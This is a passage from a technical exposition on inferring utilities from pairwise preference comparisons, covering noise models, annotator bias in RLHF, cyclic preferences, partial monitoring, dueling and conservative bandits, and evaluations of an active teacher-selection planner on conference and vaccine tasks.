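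A learner can avoid choosing a curve if it can vary something else that affects the choice. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, leave the shape of the noise distribution open and use a measurable influence that varies continuously and is independent of the noise. A payment could play this role. Suppose the felt differences of +1 and −4 from the first example are in euros, and the learner attaches payments to either option:

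- With a payment for the second option, the teacher still picks the first option 70% of the time until the payment reaches €1, and never after that. The area under this curve is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- With a payment for the first option, the teacher still picks the second option 30% of the time until the payment reaches €4. The area is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

The difference between the areas is −€0.50, which is the true utility gap. This calculation doesn't require the symmetric noise that Song and colleagues assume, but the payments must cover the full range of felt differences. In their example of a failure, the outside influence always has a size between 2 and 5, while the gap and the noise are each at most 1. The outside influence then decides every answer, so we cannot estimate the size of the gap from the answers.

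### Attention and systematic bias

A teacher may also favour an option for reasons unrelated to its utility, such as its length or familiar format, or may overlook an important difference. Xing models both problems with the equation

log-odds of i over j = default + attention × (U(i) − U(j)).

The default is a pull towards one option regardless of its merit. Attention replaces β and may differ from pair to pair. Xing proves that comparisons cannot separate utilities, attention and defaults, because for any utilities there are defaults that reproduce the observed probabilities exactly. The table gives two explanations of Professor 4's answers, both with attention 0.5.

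| Pair | Log-odds | Utilities 8, 5 and 1 | Utilities 1, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application over Benchmark | 1.5 | 1.5, no default | −2, default of 3.5 |
| Benchmark over Theory | 2 | 2, no default | −1.5, default of 3.5 |
| Application over Theory | 3.5 | 3.5, no default | −3.5, default of 7 |

Under the second explanation, Theory papers are most useful to the student, but the professor has a strong habit of choosing applied work. More answers to the same questions would not help the recommender tell the explanations apart.

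If the learner can rule out defaults, the answers reveal the order within each pair that the teacher attends to, but not how far apart the utilities are. Utilities of 6, 5 and 1 fit the same answers if the professor's attention is 1.5 for Application and Benchmark, 0.5 for Benchmark and Theory, and 0.7 for Application and Theory. ICML would then be the best conference instead of ICLR. Likewise, an even split of answers may mean that the items are equally good or that the teacher missed a large difference. Xing considers this a particular danger in training AI systems, where a fluent answer can be misleading in ways that annotators don't notice.

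The angle-judgment data show signs of both effects. The slope relating choices to the true difference varied sixfold between people. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of true difference. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

To correct a systematic bias, the learner needs information from outside the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that an annotator's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and lowers β when that probability is high. Suppose three biased answers favour item 1 and one unbiased answer favours item 2. With β = 1 for all four, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts item 1's utility 1.10 above item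 2's. With β = 0.1 for the biased answers and 0.9 for the unbiased one, it puts item 2's utility 1.68 above item 1's.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels that favoured the biased response three times out of four. The resulting models chose unbiased responses more often than models trained with a fixed β. The researchers tuned the method using the test questions' known biases and reference answers. Disputed questions of value have no reference answers, and a learner that discounts answers the judge considers biased may end up learning the judge's opinions.

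### Checks on the fitted model

A learner can check its calibration by comparing its predictions with answers held out of the fit. If the model predicts a probability of 0.8 for each of 200 such answers, about 160 should favour the predicted item, and a count outside the range from 149 to 171 would suggest poor calibration. The pattern of misses can indicate the cause. For example, a teacher who answers at random one time in ten is right at most 95% of the time, so a model that ignores random answers would be too confident about pairs with the widest utility gaps. The held-out answers should include pairs that are absent from the fit, since the model may match pairs it was fitted to just by reproducing their observed answer frequencies.

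Repeating a question tests whether the teacher has a stable preference to model. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. The two scores, on a 100-point scale, differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. A learner that repeats questions should therefore also vary their wording.

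Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, but part of that difference may be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Repeating questions also cannot reveal a stable misunderstanding, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every consistency test.

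The most direct test of the logistic curve is whether, for three options A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over B and B over C sum to the log-odds of choosing A over C. They do for Professor 4, where probabilities of 0.818 and 0.881 imply a third of 0.971. Other link functions predict a different third probability from the same two. The Cauchy curve, which Yamasaki used in simulations, approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the others, so the teacher still chooses the worse option fairly often even when the utility gap is wide.

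| Link function | First gap as a share of the second | Predicted probability for Application over Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.77 | 0.981 |
| Logistic | 0.75 | 0.971 |
| Cauchy | 0.61 | 0.924 |

The expected discrepancy in log-odds would reach twice its standard error after about 120 answers per pair if the true curve were Cauchy, and after about 1,300 if it were normal. A modest dataset can therefore reveal a badly wrong curve but can rarely distinguish the logistic from the normal, which give nearly the same ratio of gaps anyway.

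The third probability can also test the weaker assumptions. If it is below 0.881, no single noise distribution for all pairs fits. If it is below one half, even symmetric noise with a different distribution for each pair doesn't fit.

When comparisons link N items, there is one independent check for each compared pair beyond the first N − 1. Xing ran such a test on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of 32 models, which allows 43 checks. No set of utilities could account for 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008).

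The logistic model is therefore not exactly right for these votes, but the estimated loss is only 0.0013 bits per vote. The discrepancy could come from variation in attention, or from pooling votes from people with different utilities or votes about different kinds of prompt. The evidence against the model weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

Passing all these checks does not show that the log-odds measure utility. In the table of Professor 4's defaults, the log-odds add up perfectly under both explanations, and both would lead to the same predictions and repeated answers.

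### Cyclic preferences

Log-odds can fail to add up even when the items have a clear order. The teacher's choices can also form a cycle, which leaves no such order. Suppose a teacher picks A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and C over A with probability 0.6. If the noise is symmetric, the item picked more often in each pair must have the higher utility, which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

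Chance should be ruled out first, because it can produce cycles in the observed majorities. If three items are equally good and the learner collects the same odd number of answers about each pair, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Pooling answers from different people can also produce cycles that are not due to chance. If three professors rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB and never err, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

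A single teacher with asymmetric noise can also produce a cycle, even though every item has a definite utility. Suppose the value the teacher feels for each item is equally likely to be any of three numbers: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. Each item averages 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that response times may help in such cases. If response times confirm that two of the three majorities match the teacher's utilities, the third must be misleading.

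Without utilities, the learner can still estimate the preference probabilities and look for a winner by some other definition. A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item more than half the time. The example with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 has none, because each item usually loses to another. A Borda winner is the item with the highest average probability of beating the others, and at least one always exists. The Borda scores here are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C, so A is the Borda winner even though it usually loses to C.

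Borda scores also take relatively few comparisons to estimate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe how to reduce the task to an ordinary bandit problem, in which the learner compares an item with a randomly chosen opponent and treats a win as a reward of 1. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of items, with no assumption about the preference matrix. Measuring each of 100 scores to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 73,800 comparisons, while measuring every pair that accurately takes 3.65 million.

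But adding a duplicate item can change a Borda ranking, as it can any ranking by average win rate. Here, adding an exact copy of C would make B the Borda winner. Adding copies of losing items cannot displace a Condorcet winner.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats Borda scores as one of several rankings that a learner can calculate directly from preference probabilities. Another is rank centrality, which scores each item by the share of time a reader would spend on it if they kept switching items, moving from i to j with a probability proportional to how often j beats i. In the original three-item example, the shares are 0.347 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.329 for C, so A still comes first, but C now ranks above B.

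Frauen and colleagues derive confidence intervals for such scores that remain valid when a machine-learning model estimates the probabilities. They also stress that no ranking method is best for every purpose. For the conference recommender, none of these scores measures how much utility the student would gain. Averaging Borda scores over the papers at ICLR, for example, would give only their chance of winning comparisons.

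## Using the estimates to make decisions

Comparisons do not determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, but many decisions do not depend on either. To find out what a decision depends on, we can change the utilities and see whether the best choice changes.

If the recommender only has to name the best paper type, the order is enough. Replacing utilities of 8, 5 and 1 with 100, 2 and 1 still leaves Application first. Choosing a conference takes more, because every conference offers a mixture of types. With A, B and T for the utilities of Application, Benchmark and Theory papers, ICLR's expected utility minus ICML's is

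0.6A − 0.8B + 0.2T = 0.6(A − T) − 0.8(B − T).

As long as Benchmark papers are better than Theory papers, ICLR is the better conference exactly when

(A − T) / (B − T) > 4/3.

The true ratio is 7/4, so ICLR is the better choice. If Application papers were worth between 5 and 6.33, they would still rank first but ICML would be the better choice, so a ranking alone is not enough to decide.

The ranking alone is enough to rule out AAAI. ICLR offers an Application paper 80% of the time, compared with 20% for AAAI, and something better than Theory 80% of the time, compared with 40% for AAAI. If one conference is more likely than another to offer a paper above each cut-off in the ranking, it has the higher expected utility for any utilities in that order. The ranking isn't enough to choose between ICLR and ICML, because ICLR has more Application papers but ICML has no Theory papers.

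The ratio does not depend on β. Professor 4's log-odds are 3.5 for Application over Theory and 2 for Benchmark over Theory, so the ratio is 1.75, and doubling β would double both log-odds. The recommender can therefore use log-odds in place of utilities and still find the best conference. This works only if β is the same in both comparisons. If a professor with a β of 0.7 had compared Benchmark with Theory, the log-odds for that comparison would be 2.8. The ratio would fall to 1.25, and a recommender that ignored the difference in β would choose ICML.

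### Fees bring back the unit

Now suppose that each question carries a fee. Professor 4's log-odds for Benchmark over Theory are known to be 2, and those for Application over Benchmark are equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. ICLR's lead over ICML on the log-odds scale is therefore either 0.5 or −0.1. The recommender chooses ICLR, which is ahead by 0.2 on average. Learning which value is correct would let it switch to ICML when ICML is ahead, a gain of 0.1 half of the time. Over 200 recommendations, the expected gain is 10.

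About 30 answers would usually tell the two cases apart. At 0.3 units of utility per answer, the fees total 9. But the gain of 10 is in log-odds, and the recommender has to divide it by β before comparing it with the fees. The gain is worth 20 units if β is 0.5, which is more than the fees, but only 5 if β is 2. The recommender cannot learn β from more answers, so it needs an anchor for the unit, such as a known β or choices with payments attached.

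In their conference task, Freedman and colleagues charged fees of 1, 2 and 3 units for the three professors and multiplied all three by a common factor, which they varied. As the factor rose, their planner asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### Totals bring back the zero

Suppose the student's supervisor trusts ICML and will accept any recommendations that yield at least 90% of the utility ICML would give. AAAI yields 3.2 units a day and ICML yields 5.6, so AAAI reaches 57% and fails. If every paper were worth 40 units more, AAAI would yield 43.2 and ICML 45.6, so AAAI would reach 95% and pass. Comparisons between two papers cannot reveal those extra 40 units. A limit on the difference, such as "no more than 1 unit a day below ICML", would require knowing the unit of utility but not its zero point.

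The zero point of the utility scale also affects whether to ask a question. In the hidden-utility bandit, a question uses a day on which the student reads nothing, and the model assigns that day a utility of zero. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the benefit of an answer, but it increases the utility lost by missing a day's reading by 10.

| Decision | What it needs | Changes to the utilities that do not affect it |
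|---|---|---|
| Which paper type is best | The order | Any change that keeps the order |
| Which conference is best | Ratios between gaps | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
| Whether an answer is worth its fee | Gaps in the unit of the fee | Adding a constant |
| Whether to skip a day's reading to ask a free question | The zero | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Whether the total reaches 90% of a baseline's | The zero | Multiplying by a positive number |
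| Whether the total reaches 1,000 units | The zero and the unit | None |

### Acting without seeing the reward

Partial monitoring is the general theory of decisions whose rewards the learner never sees. In each round the learner picks an action, receives a hidden gain or loss, and sees a signal. The learner knows how losses and signals depend on the state of the world, but does not see that state. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that can deliver an email, move it to the spam folder or pay an expert to classify it. Only the expert's answer reveals whether the email was spam. Another example is a service that answers prompts with either a cheap language model or an expensive one, and finds out whether the cheap model was right only when it pays for the expensive one.

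The difficulty of such a problem depends on what the learner has to give up for information. A problem is globally observable if the learner can work out the difference in utility between any two actions that could be best by combining signals from any actions, including poor ones. It is locally observable if the learner can do this using only actions at least as good as the ones it is comparing, as Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) explain in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) prove in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that every problem of the type they study with finitely many actions belongs to one of four classes. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

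| Class | Condition | Growth of worst-case regret over T rounds | Regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | None | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

Whether the spam filter's problem is easy or hard depends on the expert's fee. If the fee is less than half the cost of a mistake, paying the expert is the best action when spam and ordinary email are about equally common, so the problem is easy. If the fee is higher than that, guessing the more common class is always cheaper on average. The filter can then learn only by paying the expert, which is never the best action, so the problem is hard. The language-model service's problem is easy because the expensive model provides the information and is also the right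 choice whenever the cheap one fails too often.

By the same reasoning, the hidden-utility bandit is hard if reading any paper is better than reading none and later days count as much as earlier ones. Recommending a conference reveals which paper is drawn but not its utility, and asking a question earns no utility.

A rough calculation shows where the power of 2/3 comes from. Suppose the recommender asks Professor 4 n questions about random pairs and then follows its estimate for T days. The loss from asking the questions is about 6n in missed reading. The estimate of ICLR's lead over ICML then has a standard error of about 5.7/√n. A wrong choice is likely only if the true lead is small, so the expected loss from following the estimate is at most about 0.17 standard errors a day, or roughly T/√n in total. The combined loss, 6n + T/√n, is smallest when n = (T/12)^(2/3), which is 19 questions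 for 1,000 days and 1,900 for a million. With that choice of n, both parts of the loss grow as T^(2/3).

### Free choice of pairs, and restricted choice

Dueling bandits are easy because the comparisons are also the actions that earn utility. Suppose Application and Benchmark are the two contenders. Showing both earns the average of their utilities, and the answer is evidence about the gap between them, which the learner needs to estimate. A few comparisons reveal a large gap, and if the gap is small, each comparison loses little utility. After t comparisons the error in the estimated gap is of order 1/√t, so the learner loses about that much per round, and the losses over T rounds add up to about 2√T.

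Gajane and Urvoy (2015) prove the √T rate in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, for options that are each worth 0 or 1 in any given round. Replacing item j with item i in a pair changes the learner's earnings by half the gap between i and j, whatever the other item in the pair is, and a direct comparison of i and j reveals that gap. Comparisons don't reveal the level of the utilities, but regret doesn't depend on it. If every option is worth 0, or every option is worth 1, all comparisons are ties. The learner earns nothing in the first case and 1 per round in the second, but its regret is zero in both. Kirschner and colleagues reach the same rate for a learner that sees a noisy measurement of the gap. Neither model uses the logistic curve, but the bound for GINOP, the pair-selection rule of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, grows at the same rate for logistic choices.

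The rate changes if the learner may compare only certain pairs. Suppose the recommender may show Application with Theory and Benchmark with Theory, but never Application with Benchmark. It can still work out the gap between Application and Benchmark by subtraction, but every informative comparison includes a Theory paper. If Application is worth 8 and Benchmark 7.9, the recommender would lose 0.05 per round by comparing them directly. It loses about 3.5 per round by comparing either with Theory, which is worth 1, however close the two contenders are. The problem is therefore hard, and Kirschner and colleagues' bound for such problems grows as T^(2/3). The bound also increases with the number of comparisons needed to link the two most distant contenders. If no chain of permitted pairs links two contenders, the problem is hopeless, but items that can never be best need no links.

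Some popular rules fail on hard problems because they only take actions that might be best. Thompson sampling, for example, takes the best action for a random draw from the learner's beliefs. In the hidden-utility bandit that action is always a conference, so the learner would never ask a question. Kirschner and colleagues instead use information-directed sampling, which chooses the probability of each action to minimise

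(expected regret)² / expected information.

Suppose that recommending the best-looking conference could lose up to 1 unit and reveals nothing about utilities, while asking a question loses 6. If the recommender asks with probability p, its expected regret is at most 1 + 5p, and the information it gains is proportional to p. The ratio of the square of this bound to the information gained is smallest at p = 0.2, so the recommender asks on one day in five. When the possible loss from a recommendation falls to 0.1, it asks on about one day in 59. Kirschner and colleagues prove that this single method achieves nearly the best possible growth rate of regret in all four classes.

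Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a cruder method, in which the learner usually follows its current estimate and occasionally explores at random, also achieves the optimal growth rate in hard problems. Their analysis lets the probabilities vary with the context, such as the text of an email, but assumes that the true model is among the learner's candidates. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that growth rates of √T in easy problems and T^(2/3) in hard ones remain achievable even if an adversary fixes the sequence of losses in advance.

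### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Regret over a long run says little about how badly users fare at the start. *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, released in October 2026, adds a promise that the learner has to keep after every round, which is to do at least a fraction 1 − α as well as a trusted baseline. For learners that see numerical rewards, an existing algorithm called CLUCB keeps such a promise with a running test. It may try something new only if

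lowest plausible total from its own choices + baseline's total in fallback rounds ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total over all rounds.

If the test fails, the learner uses the baseline. With numerical rewards, the lowest plausible total gets closer to the true total as data arrive. Deb and colleagues prove that this may not happen with comparisons, even if the learner knows the baseline's exact utility in every round.

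In the counterexample, two new items appear in each round. With α = 0.1, each has utility 0.5 + 0.225u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The baseline always picks the worse item, so the promise would hold whatever the learner showed. But the 0.5 is common to all items, so it can't be learned from comparisons. Because utilities of 0.225u would fit the comparisons equally well, the test has to allow for them. It can therefore count at most 0.225 per round for the learner's own choices, while the promise requires at least 0.45. As long as the confidence region contains the true utilities, the learner has to fall back in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs. Its regret grows in proportion to T, though the proven minimum is only about 0.0014 per round.

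The failure comes from the form of the test. Deb and colleagues point out that a learner that knows the baseline's utility can write any other item's utility as the baseline's plus a gap. Comparisons measure only the gap, so the unknown 0.5 drops out and the learner can meet the original guarantee.

Their own algorithm avoids the need for a zero by changing the promise. An item's score is the chance that a user would prefer it to the best item on offer, so only gaps matter. The best item scores one half, and a pair counts as much as its better item. The learner keeps a safety budget that starts at zero, and in each round it takes these steps:

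1. Propose the most informative pair among the items that might be best, and calculate the largest regret c that this pair could have.
2. Credit the pair with a score of 1/2 − c/4, which its better item is sure to reach, and subtract 1 − α times the baseline's score.
3. If adding the result leaves the budget at zero or above, show the pair.
4. Otherwise show the baseline with an informative partner, and add α times the baseline's score to the budget.

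Suppose α is 0.1 and the baseline's score is 0.4. A pair with a possible regret of 1 changes the budget by 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, and each fallback adds 0.04, so the learner can show such a pair after three fallbacks. As answers arrive, c shrinks and the fallbacks eventually stop. Deb and colleagues prove a limit on the number of fallbacks that does not depend on T.

Guaranteeing a fraction of an item's score is different from guaranteeing the same fraction of its utility. In Professor 4's judgment, a Benchmark paper beats an Application paper 18.2% of the time. If that win rate is the score, guaranteeing 90% of it allows an item about 0.26 units of utility worse than Benchmark, whereas guaranteeing 90% of Benchmark's utility of 5 allows one 0.5 units worse.

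In the paper's main simulation, α was 0.05, and each of 10,000 rounds offered 50 items, 14% of them better than the baseline. Without the safety test, the learner's total score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's on average and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. With the test, it never fell below 99.1%, but regret was 1.39 times as high. Always choosing the baseline produced 3.5 times as much regret as the learner with the test. Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence radius to 5% of its proven value for the learner with the test and to 2% for the one without it, so the safety theorem doesn't apply to these runs.

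### Planning questions and recommendations together

Active Teacher Selection, the planner of Freedman and colleagues, chooses each day between all the conferences and all the professors. They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the learner cannot see the state of the world and has to act on its beliefs about it. Here the state consists of the utilities and the proportions of papers at each conference, and it never changes. A recommendation earns the conference's expected utility, and a question costs its fee. Each day the planner works roughly as follows:

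1. It draws a candidate set of utilities and proportions from its beliefs.
2. It simulates a short sequence of recommendations and questions, generating the papers and answers from that candidate.
3. It estimates the value of the days after that sequence by assuming that it will always recommend the conference that then looks best.
4. It repeats this many times, takes the first action with the highest average result, and updates its beliefs with what it sees.

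Asking a question yields no utility that day, so any benefit must come on later days, which makes step 3 important. If the planner treated recommendations on those days as random, an answer could not improve them. Freedman and colleagues tried that assumption and another in which all later actions are random, and both yielded less utility.

With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a lasting gain of 1 unit of utility a day is worth about 100 units in total. For a recommender that would otherwise stay with ICML, discovering that ICLR is better is worth as much as 18 days of reading. As the number of simulations per decision grows, the planner's choices approach the best possible ones given its beliefs, but the paper proves no bound for a limited number of simulations.

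### Results in the conference task

Freedman and colleagues tested the planner on 20 versions of the conference task with different utilities and proportions. They ran each method 25 times on each version, for 1,000 steps per run. Three competing methods followed a fixed schedule, running Algorithm 1 with 50, 100 or 200 steps of random exploration and then always recommending the conference with the highest estimate. Two others learned nothing; one took random actions and the other made random recommendations.

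The planner earned the most discounted utility and estimated the utilities most accurately. It asked fewer questions at the start than the learners with fixed schedules, but kept asking occasionally. It chose the best conference about as often as the learners that explored for 100 or 200 steps. According to the paper, the planner and the learners with fixed schedules chose it about three times as often as random actions would, and about twice as often as random recommendations would. There are six actions and three conferences, so these multiples imply that they chose the best conference on roughly 50% to 67% of days and did something else on the rest.

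The fixed schedules were weak competitors. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 50 steps carry 39% of the total weight and the first 200 carry 87%. In the conference example, random recommendations would earn 513 units in total. A learner that explores for 50 steps, asking questions in half of them, and then recommends ICLR every day would earn 501, and one that explores for 200 steps would earn 311. The fixed schedules also relied on Professor 2, who is almost useless. The experiment shows that a planner can avoid a bad schedule, but a short schedule with a better teacher would have been a harder test.

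It is also unclear how the planner could have learned the ratio that decides between ICLR and ICML. Professor 1 guesses, Professor 2 is too noisy for the planner to measure a gap in 1,000 steps, and Professor 3 reveals only the order. Anything the planner estimated beyond the order probably came from the prior. A learner that starts with a uniform prior from 0 to 10 and discovers only the order will estimate utilities of about 7.5, 5 and 2.5, which put ICLR ahead by 1 unit. It would recommend ICLR with equal confidence even if Application papers were worth 6 and ICML were better.

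### Results in the vaccine trial

In the second application, the learner can give a patient Vaccine A, Vaccine B or no vaccine, or run one of three COVID-19 tests. The expected utilities are 7.5 for Vaccine A, 5.75 for Vaccine B and 5 for no vaccine. Unlike in the conference task, the order of the items is enough to choose among these three. Vaccine A leaves the most patients without symptoms and the fewest with a fever, so it is best for any utilities that rank no symptoms above a cough and a cough above a fever.

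The planner identified Vaccine A with few tests. The fixed schedules also identified it but tested much more. The method that chose arms at random and never tested earned slightly more than the planner. Whenever the learner runs a test, it forgoes a patient's utility, which averages 6.1 units when the arm is chosen at random. Freedman and colleagues think the random method probably earned more because it avoided the high cost of testing, but even the most expensive test costs only 0.31 units, about a twentieth of the forgone utility.

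If the discount factor is 0.99 here too, a learner that begins with 21 tests and then always gives Vaccine A earns no more than random choice, even if the tests are free. This figure depends on counting a step spent on a test as worth 0, as the model does, which is less than the 0.5 it assigns to a patient with a fever. If such a step were worth 5, the average without a vaccine, the learner would break even with random choice at 83 tests. The total also leaves out the value of knowing the best vaccine once the trial is over, although finding it is one of the paper's two stated goals for the trial.

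In both applications, Freedman and colleagues gave the learner every teacher's β, and the simulated teachers used the same values. They tested their method for estimating β without running the planner on the estimates. If every β were wrong by the same factor, the ratios between utility gaps would still be correct, but the planner could misjudge which questions are worth their cost.

An error about a single teacher could do more damage. If the planner used a β of 50 for Professor 4, a single vote for Benchmark over Application would lead it to assign nearly all its probability to Benchmark papers being at least as good, and Professor 4 votes that way 18% of the time. Freedman and colleagues note that the planner could learn each β along with the utilities, but this would make the planning problem larger and harder to solve.
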